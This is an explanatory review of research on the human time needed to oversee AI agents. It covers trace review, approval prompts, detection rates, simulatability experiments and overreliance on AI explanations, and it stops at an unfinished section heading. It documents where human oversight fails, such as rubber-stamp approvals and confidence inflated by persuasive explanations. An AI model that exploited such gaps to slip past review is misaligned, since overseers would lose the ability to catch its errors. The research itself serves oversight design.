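# How much human time it takes to oversee an AI agent

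## What oversight time is and what it consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, usually in many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent opens web pages, runs commands, edits files and sends messages. The person who gave it the job may see only the end result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses nearly the same definition.

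Agents make mistakes, some of them serious or irreversible, so developers, companies and lawmakers want people to oversee them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Oversight time is all the time people spend noticing, understanding, judging and correcting an agent's actions.

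*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a web agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on the listings site Apartments.com. The agent enters a location, sets the student filter, sorts by price from low to high and returns an address, 10 Ferris St. The filter and sorting are correct, but the agent has searched in Highland Park, a separate small city that Detroit almost completely surrounds. The answer is therefore wrong, but the address alone doesn't show that.

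A trace is the record of a run that a person gets to see. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), it usually contains the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries, references and screenshots. A turn is the work an agent does between one human input and its next stop, whether it stops because it has finished, it has a question or the user interrupted it. The Detroit run is a single turn, with one request and one answer.

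### The parts of oversight time

Before the apartment hunter can catch the mistake, they need a reason to check, and a plausible address at a plausible rent doesn't give them one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology company use a web agent, and four of them checked its work only when something in the result seemed unlikely or wrong. Noticing a problem can take no time, as when an error message appears, but a user may also never notice it.

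The person then has to find the relevant material. Zhang and colleagues went through 96 recorded runs of web agents by hand and marked the steps a person would need in order to trace or verify the answer. A run had about 12 steps on average, and only about 3 of them were needed. The rest were homepages loading, scrolling, dead ends and retries. In the Detroit run, the search ends at the name in the location box.

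Someone who knows the local map can understand that name in a second, but understanding a program takes longer, especially if somebody else wrote it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about their coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). One developer found that even for a change as small as a font size, most of the effort went into understanding the agent's code. Another compared the job to reading someone else's handwriting.

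Judging is a separate step, though from the inside it may feel like the same one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, to do with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a hidden defect that the supplied checks did not catch. One billing function, for example, ignored refunds where it should have subtracted them. A test with a charge and an equal refund exposes this at once, because the balance should come out at zero. The researchers followed 71 of these hidden-defect cases from stage to stage:

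| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checking aimed at a risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| Output that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects by other routes. In the five cases that account for the drop from 35 to 30, the participant had produced the evidence but did not see what it meant.

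Correcting an agent takes time both to make the fix and to check it. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after each repair they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. One developer had found that redirecting an agent in the middle of a run did not work, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. The apartment hunter's correction takes less time, because the page is still open and they can change the location while keeping the filter and the sorting.

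Eight of the twelve people in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work. Each check then requires two switches, one to the run and one back to the other work, and the first can be slow. A participant who missed the moment when a result came in said "it's hard for me to go back."

Comprehension time is the time between seeing the material and reaching a judgement about it. It is the hardest part of oversight time to observe because reading and thinking leave no marks in a log, unlike opening a page, running a test or sending a correction. Dissanayake and colleagues found that when participants in the Python experiment repaired the hidden defect, they spent 62 percent of their time on the task not typing, compared with 43 percent when the defect stayed in. Typing speed and cursor movement did not separate the two outcomes, and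 neither eye tracking nor a smartwatch that recorded heart and breathing signals did so reliably. Time spent not typing was therefore one of the better signs of comprehension, but people also stop typing for other reasons. For example, one person the researchers had interviewed beforehand scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

### Before, during and after the run

A person can oversee an agent before it acts, while it acts or after it has finished, and timing the oversight would measure something different at each stage.

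Some oversight work happens before the agent acts, when developers write standing instructions, list things the agent must never delete, and discuss a plan with it. Timing that starts with the run leaves this work out. A log can time the response to an approval prompt, which is a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares the approval mechanisms of agent products, also describes plan-level approval, where a single decision about the whole plan replaces the step-by-step prompts. The log then shows one period of reading instead of many short waits during which the agent is idle.

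The time a person takes to answer a prompt can include time away from the screen, such as a lunch break. Even careful review may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show the command rather than its effect on the user's files. The command "python3 setup.py" takes a moment to read, but approving it allows everything inside the script, which could take an hour to read. Approving a plan can also miss problems. A plan to search Detroit, filter for students and sort by price would have deserved approval, but the agent could still have ended up in Highland Park.

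Watching a run from start to finish takes as long as the run lasts. Few of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did anything like this. Instead, they glanced at the log or became suspicious when the agent took unusually long. The interviews took place in summer 2025 with people who gave their agents small, quick jobs, so the finding may not apply to long runs, where watching takes more time but discovering a problem late also wastes more. Logs are little help in timing this kind of oversight, because they record when a user interrupts but not the attention that came before. Anthropic found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, its coding agent, they more often let it act without manual approval and also interrupt it more often. Their oversight therefore shifts from approving actions, which logs can time fairly well, to monitoring and interrupting, which logs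 time badly.

Verification means deciding whether an answer or action is correct, and post-hoc verification happens after the agent has finished. It is the easiest part of oversight to time, and most experiments time it, but they stop the clock at different points. Zhang and colleagues timed participants from the start of the task until they submitted a final answer, with a limit of five minutes. Their figure includes correction, because participants had to find the right answer within that time if the agent was wrong. In their last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues stopped the clock when the participant answered yes or no to whether the result was correct. Times from the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable. Neither study's times include returning to other work, or most of the time it takes to notice that something needs checking, since the researchers had told everyone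 to check. Zhang and colleagues concede that people probably verify less in everyday use.

### Running time and unaided time

Two other durations turn up in the same discussions, and neither is oversight time.

How long an agent runs doesn't determine how much time a person needs to oversee it. Anthropic reported that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, while at the start of January one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Even in 45 seconds, an agent can write more code than a person can read in that time. Mitchell and colleagues make a central complaint of this, that users have to process actions and outputs that agents generate faster than anyone can meaningfully review. But a long run may leave little to review, as when an agent searches listings for 45 minutes and returns one address and one page to check.

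Oversight time is different from the time a person would need to do the task unaided. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this unaided time to measure a task's difficulty. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50 percent success rate, tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. The five hours are the time a human would need to do the task, not the model's running time or the time someone would spend checking its work.

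Unaided time is relevant to oversight because one way to check an agent's work is to redo the task. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one of the two interfaces showed only the agent's answer, source links and a step-by-step trace. Participants using it reached the right answer in 42 trials, and in 10 of those they had started by doing the task themselves in their own browser. People who check this way save little or no time by delegating. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note from earlier research that when an agent communicates badly, people may take longer to verify its work than to do the task themselves.

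Someone who lacks the skill to do a task cannot redo it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about shipping a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". It is hard to say how long the feature would have taken without help. The review still took a definite amount of time, though it is doubtful how many mistakes it could have caught.

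### Why time needs a detection rate beside it

Verification is closely related to simulatability, which is how accurately a person can predict a model's output, with or without its explanation. Someone who has seen the agent confuse the two cities before may correctly predict Highland Park every time, but the apartment is still in the wrong city. Someone else may have no idea what the agent will return and still spot the error as soon as they see the page. The time people take to predict an output is therefore not a measure of the time they take to verify it.

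People also need a standard of correctness to verify an agent's work, and they do not always set one in advance. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five out of six, and decided that was probably good enough. Timed experiments mostly avoid this problem by using tasks with one right answer.

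Overreliance means accepting a wrong output from an AI system. In a second study by the same researchers, six of the twelve people who mistook a wrong answer for a right one explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The process in the Detroit run would easily look reasonable too, because the agent used the right website, filter and sorting.

The detection rate is the share of wrong or dangerous items that the overseer catches. If 95 runs out of 100 are fine, a reviewer who approves everything within one second is right 95 percent of the time but has a detection rate of zero. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is just as useless, so false alarms count as well. Real reviewers can drift some way towards approving everything. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that 73 percent knew of at least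 one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and that knowing of one was not associated with more careful approval. Developers in safety-critical work reported approving without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

Overall accuracy can hide the same weakness to a lesser degree. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants using the plainer interface submitted the right answer 75 percent of the time overall, but 89 percent when the agent was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. The 61 percent figure is the relevant one for oversight, although it is stricter than a detection rate because participants also had to supply the correct answer. Their mean time of 168 seconds covers only trials in which they submitted the right answer.

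People can nearly always work faster by accepting more errors (the speed-accuracy trade-off), so measuring time alone will make error-prone work look efficient. In the Python experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates the time detection took. Ranking the sessions by speed would still favor those where participants missed the defect. The participants could not have corrected this ranking, since Dissanayake and colleagues report that in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

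## Experiments on predicting a model from its explanation

People who can predict what an AI system will do have less to check. If the apartment hunter had known that their web agent tends to mix up Detroit and Highland Park, they could have looked at the location box first and ignored most of the trace. A good explanation should help people make such predictions. Researchers test this by showing people an explanation and asking them to predict the model's output.

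The test has two forms. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. Most of the models in these experiments return a single label or a yes-or-no answer, which makes predictions easy to score. Only one of the studies below involves an agent, which plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

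### The cost of an explanation in seconds

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) told participants that a computer system had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each one liked to eat. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens' tastes, so they had to rely on the explanation. Each question was about a different alien, so they also couldn't use what they had learned from earlier questions.

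The explanation was a set of if-then rules. In one question, it was the weekend and the alien was coughing. Under the rules, an alien that was coughing or checking the news counted as "windy", and a windy alien should get fruit and grains on a weekend. The participant saw a recommended meal and a small dictionary (which listed bagels as grains, for instance), and said whether the meal fit the rules. A second version of the experiment used the same logic but replaced the settings and meals with symptoms and medicines.

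The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and the recommended meal fitted them in half of the questions. Participants only had to work out what followed from the rules, not whether the rules were true. Their response time, measured from when the question appeared until they pressed submit, is close to pure comprehension time.

A year later the same group added two more tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Participants were asked to predict a recommendation from the rules, to verify a given recommendation, and to say whether a change in one observation would change the answer. Verifying meant checking the meal against the rules, not against what the alien really likes. The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 367. They excluded nearly all the others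 for failing the practice questions, so the timings describe people who had already shown they could do the task.

Both studies varied the length of the rule set, the number of new concepts in it and the number of times a condition came up. A concept was a combination of conditions such as "coughing or checking the news". The rules either gave it a name ("windy") or spelled it out wherever it applied. Linear regressions then estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

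| Change to the explanation | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in a rule's conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

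New concepts added the most time in every column, around six seconds each in 2019. Repeated conditions added little, and in 2019 their effect was not statistically significant. The time added by each line is less certain. It fell from more than three seconds to about one between two very similar experiments by the same group, perhaps partly because the earlier one contained only verification questions. The 2019 paper is also inconsistent about the effect of length, which is described as significant only for recipes in the text but, judging by the p-values in the table, is significant for medicines instead.

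In the recipe version of the 2019 experiment on concepts, each extra concept adds 5.88 seconds, so a rule set with three concepts takes about 12 seconds longer than a rule set with one. Verifying an answer instead of predicting one adds another 15.4 seconds. If these effects add up, someone who verifies an answer against three concepts needs about 27 seconds more than someone who predicts an answer from one. Spelling the concepts out instead of naming them takes 7.9 seconds less, which reduces the difference to about 19 seconds. Eight extra lines of ordinary rules add about 8 seconds. The regression weights give only differences in time, because Lage and colleagues subtracted each participant's average time before they ran the regression.

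In the six experiments of 2019, people took 4 to 16 seconds longer to verify an answer than to come up with one. Lage and colleagues suspect that people verify by working out the answer themselves and then comparing. The prediction questions were also easier to get right, since any recommendation that satisfied the alien counted as correct. Questions about a changed input took 9 to 21 seconds longer than prediction and were the slowest kind in five of the six experiments. People also got them wrong more often.

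More complicated explanations made people slower, but hardly less accurate. In the 2019 study, none of the changes in the table had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The design largely explains this. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and excluded people who made mistakes during practice. The remaining participants dealt with the extra difficulty by taking more time. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy fell sharply, because people guessed as time ran out rather than leave a question unanswered. The table therefore shows how much extra time people needed to keep their accuracy steady, and an overseer who can't spare that time should expect more errors.

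The researchers had expected names to save time, since "windy" is shorter than "coughing or checking the news", but names slowed readers down. A reader who sees "windy" in a rule has to find its definition on another line and then come back, whereas a spelled-out condition can be read on one line. Narayanan and colleagues point out that each name also adds a line to the rule set, but the delay looked larger than extra lines alone would cause. Lage and colleagues suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the delay, but they did not test this. Code and plans written by agents are full of names defined elsewhere, though a function name may not slow a programmer by the same six seconds as the names in this experiment.

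### Whether explanations improve predictions

Everyone in the alien experiments had an explanation, so the results can't show whether having one helps. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how accurately people predicted a model's output before and after seeing explanations. One of their models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. They collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests with undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

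In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's behavior and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. Because a model is usually right, a student could score well by ignoring it and giving the true answer. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that the model was wrong in half of them.

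The study tested five kinds of explanation and reported twenty comparisons, grouped by type of data and type of test. Two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME, a method that lists the features behind an output with a weight for each, raised prediction accuracy on the income records by 11.3 percentage points, give or take 8.8. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6. The other changes ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 7.4, with margins of error too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

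In one of the failures, the model had labelled a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for conditions that all but guarantee an output, explained the label with a single condition, that the review contains the word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" instead, so the condition no longer held and the explanation didn't help the student predict the model's output. Across all five methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this case were right.

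The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, and a combination of several methods received some of the best ratings without clearly improving predictions. Students read at their own pace, so the accuracy figures aren't matched to reading times. Some students said that by the time they had to predict, they struggled to remember what they had learned.

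*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people a better chance to learn how a model behaves by letting them experiment with it. Its 173 participants read hotel reviews and guessed whether the model had classified each one as genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review until the classification flipped, while the model's confidence updated on the screen. In training rounds, but not in test rounds, most groups also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model's classification. In a 90-minute session, the average participant saw the model's response to about 225 different texts.

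One of the models was among the simplest kinds of text classifier, with a fixed weight for each word and an output that depended on the weighted sum. Participants who had never seen the weights predicted its output correctly 53.1 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for participants who had seen them and about 50 percent for random guessing.

The editing task gave different results. The other model was BERT, an early language model from Google. Some participants received word weights and a list of telltale words, both taken from a simpler model that imitated BERT. Their edits flipped BERT's output on 31.6 percent of the test reviews, against 12.4 percent for participants without explanations, yet they were no better at predicting it. Knowing a few words that push a review towards "fake" is enough to change the output, but predicting it requires accounting for the rest of the review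 too. A person overseeing an agent may likewise know how to steer it without being able to predict what it will do.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a list of weights. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted the counterfactual test to such explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Sometimes the model's actual answer differs from what its explanation leads a reader to expect. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

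Readers thought the explanation implied an answer to a little under 60 percent of the yes-or-no questions of this kind. On those questions, their expectations matched the model's answers about 80 percent of the time. The experiment had no comparison group without explanations. How convincing an explanation seemed was almost uncorrelated (0.012) with how well it predicted the model.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people's predictions of GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. They showed 28 student volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it and an altered version of the question. The volunteers had to predict GPT-4's answer to the altered version, even if they thought that answer would be wrong. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

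Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, about 14 more correct answers in 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The human results are too weak to support the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models. Explanations led to a gain for five of the seven ways of altering a question, no change for one and a loss for one. The overall gain was 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since a rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Later in the paper, Hong and Roth use a more accurate description, "modest and uneven".

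Explanations helped most when the altered question contained an extra relevant fact, raising scores from 0.76 to 0.82. They did little for questions that changed an assumption, such as asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king. On those, people scored 0.36 without explanations and 0.40 with them, both worse than chance. The volunteers' written comments suggest this was because GPT-4's explanation often covered the original conditions and left out the new one. Some explanations misled people who had been right before reading them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

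The explanations made the volunteers much more confident in their predictions but barely more accurate. For oversight, the confidence is the more worrying result, because people who feel sure of what a model will do are likely to check less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points to the same danger. In its decision experiment, explanations led people to follow the model more, largely in cases where it was wrong.

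GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well explain themselves better. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations were 5.5 points more precise than those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the yes-or-no questions. But better explanations would not help if people kept trusting them based on how convincing they sound.

### Language models in place of human subjects

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a second language model to make the predictions. Hong and Roth used both LLM judges and human volunteers. On the questions that both answered, judge and human agreed 60 percent of the time without explanations and 59 percent with them. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time.

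Explanations also appeared to help the judges far more than the volunteers. On average, they raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, compared with 2 for the volunteers. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a judge could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical condition, the weaker judge guessed on 44 percent of the questions without an explanation and on 77 percent with one. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 81 to 85 percent, so much of its apparent improvement came from answering more often.

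Chen and colleagues got better results using GPT-4 as a judge. Its agreement with their human annotators was 0.49, close to the annotators' 0.50 agreement with one another, on a measure that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect. But those annotators had passed an exam and followed a strict rule for deciding whether an explanation logically implied an answer. A language model can do that job fairly well. It is a poor substitute for people in studies of how ordinary people guess or how overconfident they become, and its running time can't be used to estimate how long a person would need to read the same text.

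Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, built a simulated user that takes reasoning time into account. They listened to 24 students think aloud and identified seven reasoning strategies. The simulated user chooses among these by weighing the chance of a right answer against the time the strategy takes. They compared it with 340 people who completed 27,600 trials. In each trial, a person either predicted how a model would classify a wine or mushroom, or changed one attribute to flip the classification.

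The simulated user matched people's answers better than several standard machine learning models did. It also reproduced most of the main patterns, including that questions about changed inputs were harder. Weights helped people most with the wines, while rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the relation between attributes and classification was less linear. Rules were harder to remember than to read. Each wine or mushroom had only six attributes, however, so this approach needs much more development before it can estimate how long a person needs to go through an agent's trace.

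### Time and accuracy in newer studies

Recent studies often record time, though rarely as their main result. The form of an explanation can greatly affect how long people take. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a decision, saw an AI suggestion and then decided again. The second decision took 1.9 times as long with the important features highlighted as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of the same kind of information, and 4.0 times as long with a text description. People were making their own decisions rather than predicting a model's, but the reading involved is similar.

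Other timings are less clear. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added a language model's explanations to charts about AI decisions and asked people how well they felt they understood them. The median time per page rose only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds in the main sample of 128 people, a difference that could be chance. In a separate sample of 63 people from October 2025, it rose by 80 to 158 percent, depending on the scenario. The researchers decided in advance not to treat these times as a measure of mental effort, because the clock also ran while people entered ratings and people could switch to another browser tab.

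The Ms. Pac-Man study comes closest to the oversight of agents. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play the game by trial and error, each with a different goal. One ate dots, one went after energy pills and ghosts, one tried to survive and one tried to lose a life as fast as possible. These agents control a game character and have none of the tools of a web or coding agent, but they do act over many steps in pursuit of a goal. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to pick the right goal from the four, so guessing would give 25 percent:

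| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action in words | 28.7% |
| Heatmap of what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

A single move rarely reveals an agent's goal, because turning left may serve the goal of getting dots as well as the goal of surviving. The heatmaps were misleading, since the most common answer for each of the four goals was wrong. People were often overconfident, and with the descriptions of the next action, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose.

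Towers and colleagues used a hidden timer to record how long each answer took. For three of the four kinds of explanation, they found no significant difference in timing between right and wrong answers. Right answers took longer only with the descriptions of the next action, possibly because people used the time to imagine how the move could serve each goal. Across participants, total time correlated with accuracy at 0.325, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In the alien experiments, people could improve their accuracy by taking longer because the rules always contained the information they needed. A heatmap of one move in Ms. Pac-Man may not contain the agent's goal at all, in which case looking at it for longer doesn't help.

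## Experiments on checking a model's answer

Knowing a model's habits helps a person decide where to look, but they still have to judge whether a given answer is right. Researchers have mostly measured how long this takes for single answers, such as a factual claim, a short program or the solution to a maths problem.

### Explanations against sources

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. Some saw only the claim. Others also got ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, or a short explanation generated by GPT-3.5 with a verdict of true or false. GPT-3.5 was given the same ten paragraphs,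 and its verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims.

On average, the explanation looks like a bargain. Workers who read it took 1.01 minutes per claim and were right 74 percent of the time. Workers with the paragraphs took 2.53 minutes and were right 73 percent of the time, and those with only the claim managed 59 percent. The picture changes when the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5 was right:

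| What workers saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Every claim is either true or false, so workers who read a wrong explanation could be right only by rejecting its verdict. Their accuracy on these claims, 35 percent, was therefore also the rate at which they detected wrong explanations. They would have done better with no explanation. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so much of the minute and a half they saved probably came from checking less.

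GPT-3.5 is out of date, and a better model would make the averages look even better. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, explanations would lead to higher overall accuracy than paragraphs with any model that was right more than about 70 percent of the time. Readers would still miss two thirds of the model's remaining errors.

Asking GPT-3.5 to argue both sides reduced overreliance, but workers then did worse on the claims it had got right. Workers given both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than those given only the paragraphs. Even the workers with paragraphs must have skimmed them, with the help of highlighted keywords, because ten paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words, far more than most people can read in two and a half minutes.

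When workers who had only an explanation did catch a wrong one, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 said a claim about where a man died and was buried was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

Overreliance has also occurred with newer models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people use online research to fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Without AI help, 475 participants completed 25.2 checks an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, and were right 75.1 percent of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7 percent of the time, but people relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing people only search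 results and selected quotations worked better on the sentences the fact-checker was unsure about, because this helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

Those uncertain sentences made up 280 of the 1,918 in the test. People judged them more accurately than the fact-checker did, at 71.3 percent against 60.5 percent. When people judged these 280 using the evidence and the fact-checker handled the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. At 25.2 checks an hour, one person would need about 76 hours to check every sentence once, or 11 hours to check only the uncertain ones. The time saved is likely to be smaller in practice, because uncertain sentences may take longer than average to check. Judging from the reported figures, the fact-checker was also wrong about roughly 125 sentences that no person looked at.

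As participants gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

### When checking is worth the effort

Explanations had also done poorly in earlier experiments. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) paired people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either could alone, but adding explanations gave people more to read without improving the pairs' accuracy further. The explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

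*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Such designs may ask for the person's own decision before showing the AI's, or make them wait for the explanation. The designs reduced overreliance more than showing explanations alone did. However, a forced wait adds time, and people trusted and liked the designs least when they performed best with them. People also became more likely to reject correct advice. The benefit went mainly to those who enjoy demanding mental work.

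Accepting an answer without checking it may be sensible if checking would take as long as doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and so use an explanation when it makes checking much easier than doing the task themselves.

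The explanations in the earlier experiments hardly reduced the work of checking an answer. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, reading an explanation could take about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photo, and the explanation gave figures for the ingredients. Checking and adding up those figures was about as much work as guessing the total.

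Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. It reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are much harder to solve. The researchers had expected a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes too. Written directions such as "left, up, right" are tedious to match to a maze, and people given them accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted route. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only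 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the model's reasoning hardly matters. They compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick. Solving a maze may require exploring most of it, but a person can check a proposed route by following it to the end.

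A correct route may not be enough to check the answer to a different question, such as which of three exits is nearest. A person would also need the shortest routes to the other two. Similarly, in the apartment example, a link to a listing is enough to check the rent and the city, but not that no other student apartment in Detroit is cheaper.

Many common explanations don't let a person verify the model's answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. A model calls the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the model, but a reader has to look at the rest of the review to see that the label is wrong.

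Fok and Weld's survey of earlier research lists 29 comparisons. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the AI or people alone. There was no such gain in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three it also appeared without explanations. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, so they may have been more likely to call a task verifiable if explanations had helped on it.

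If a check shows that an AI's answer is wrong, the person still has to do the task. Suppose the task takes *d* minutes, a reliable check takes *c* minutes and the AI is right with probability *p*. Checking first then takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*d* minutes on average, so it saves time only if *c* is less than *pd*. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, as in the mazes, the check has to take less than 80 percent of the time needed to do the task.

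Checking an AI's answers can improve accuracy without saving time. Fok and Weld imagine a person who, working alone, is right 80 percent of the time. The person is helped by an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time but always gives an explanation that can be checked. The person accepts the AI's answer when it passes the check and otherwise does the task, which raises accuracy to 82 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). The person saves time only if checking takes less than a tenth as long as doing the task.

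Both accounts predict that people will check more when checking takes less effort, and Fok and Weld's account also implies that wrong answers should take longer to deal with than right ones. The maze results fit the first prediction, although Vasconcelos and colleagues tested it by varying the effort involved and counting the errors people accepted rather than by measuring time.

The fact-checking times from Si and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. Workers who had only an explanation could check little, and they accepted it quickly whether it was right or wrong. Workers who also had the paragraphs could verify the verdict and spent 2.7 minutes per claim, but they rejected only 43 percent of the wrong verdicts. Seeing a verdict first may have affected how they read the evidence. If so, it matters when people see an answer as well as whether they can verify it.

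### How training changes the time a check needs

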